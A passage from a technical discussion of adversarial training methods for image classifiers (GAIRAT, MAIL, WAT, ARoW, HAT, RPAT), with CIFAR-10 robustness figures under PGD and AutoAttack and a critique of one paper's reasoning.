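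A related method, instance-adaptive adversarial training (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019), raises or lowers each image's radius depending on whether PGD succeeds at the current radius. Fakorede and colleagues note that its reported accuracy under PGD is lower than that of fixed-radius training.

### Changing the weights instead of the radius

Several other methods also treat images individually but keep one radius and change how much each image counts in the loss. Geometry-aware reweighting, or GAIRAT, gives more weight to images that PGD can fool in fewer steps. If the attack first succeeds after $\kappa$ of at most $T$ steps, the weight is

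$$w = \tfrac12\Big(1 + \tanh\big(5(1 - 2\kappa/T)\big)\Big).$$

With a ten-step attack, the weight is 0.998 for an image fooled after two steps and 0.5 for one fooled after five. An image that resists all ten steps has a weight of about 0.00005, so it barely affects training. MAIL and WAT also base their weights on margins, but they measure margins as differences between class probabilities.

Fakorede and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the same architecture as before:

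| Training method | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 56.1% | 51.9% |
| GAIRAT | 60.8% | 42.3% |
| MAIL | 60.5% | 47.1% |
| WAT | 56.6% | 50.0% |
| MMA | 57.1% | 44.5% |

All three reweighting methods look more robust than fixed-radius training under PGD but are less robust under AutoAttack, by almost 10 points for GAIRAT. MMA training shows the same reversal, so any hybrid tested only with PGD may seem more robust than it is. These results come from a paper proposing a competing method, but its MMA figure is close to the 44.0% that Xu and colleagues found.

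ARoW, from Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, applies weights to TRADES itself. Its loss is

$$L^{\mathrm{LS}}(x,y) + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x')\big),$$

where $L^{\mathrm{LS}}$ is a cross-entropy with slightly softened labels and $x'$ is the perturbed image. The extra factor comes from an upper bound on robust error that is exact for two classes. MART uses a similar factor but computes it from the clean image.

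ARoW increases the emphasis on fragile images, which margin-based radii reduce. In the example with a shared radius of 8/255, the factor $1-p_y(x')$ is 0.97 for the fragile image and 0.23 for the robust one, so it multiplies the ratio of their penalties, already above 60, by about four. Individual radii reduced that ratio to less than two. Yang, Kong and Kim report that ARoW achieves higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES and MART. If that result holds up, concentrating the penalty on fragile images can help TRADES, and a combination that removes most of that concentration would need strong evidence in its favour.

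HAT, or helper-based adversarial training, instead adds a loss term to TRADES, computed at a point twice as far from the clean image as the perturbed image is. This term trains the network to give that point the class that an ordinarily trained network assigns to the perturbed image. It is meant to stop margins from growing too large, much like $d_{\max}$, but the training attack still uses the same radius for every example.

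### Smoother changes along the path

RPAT, from Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, belongs in neither group. It uses a shared radius and adds a term that controls how the output changes on the way from the clean image $x$ to the perturbed image $x'$. With $h$ for the network's logits or another internal representation, the target is

$$\|h(x + a(x'-x)) - h(x)\| = a\,\|h(x') - h(x)\| \quad \text{for } 0 \le a \le 1.$$

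A quarter of the perturbation should therefore produce a quarter of the change. A linear network satisfies this condition exactly, whatever its margins, so the term alone does not push the boundary to any particular distance.

The motivation for RPAT bears on how strongly to smooth a model's output around fragile images. Wang and Liu trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a fixed radius and compared the logits before and after a PGD attack. The logits changed less for images on which the attack succeeded than for those on which it failed. They conclude that adversarial training already makes the output too uniform around fragile images, and that enforcing more consistency there harms the decision boundary.

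The measurement has a simpler explanation. An image whose true class leads by 0.5 is misclassified if that lead falls by 0.6, while an image with a lead of 5 can withstand a fall of 3. Images with small leads would therefore account for most failures even if the network had not smoothed them too much. Wang and Liu's conclusion favours smaller radii for fragile images, whereas ARoW's weighting is based on the assumption that these images need more regularisation. Training TRADES with each rule on the same network and comparing the accuracy curves at equal clean accuracy would test both assumptions directly.
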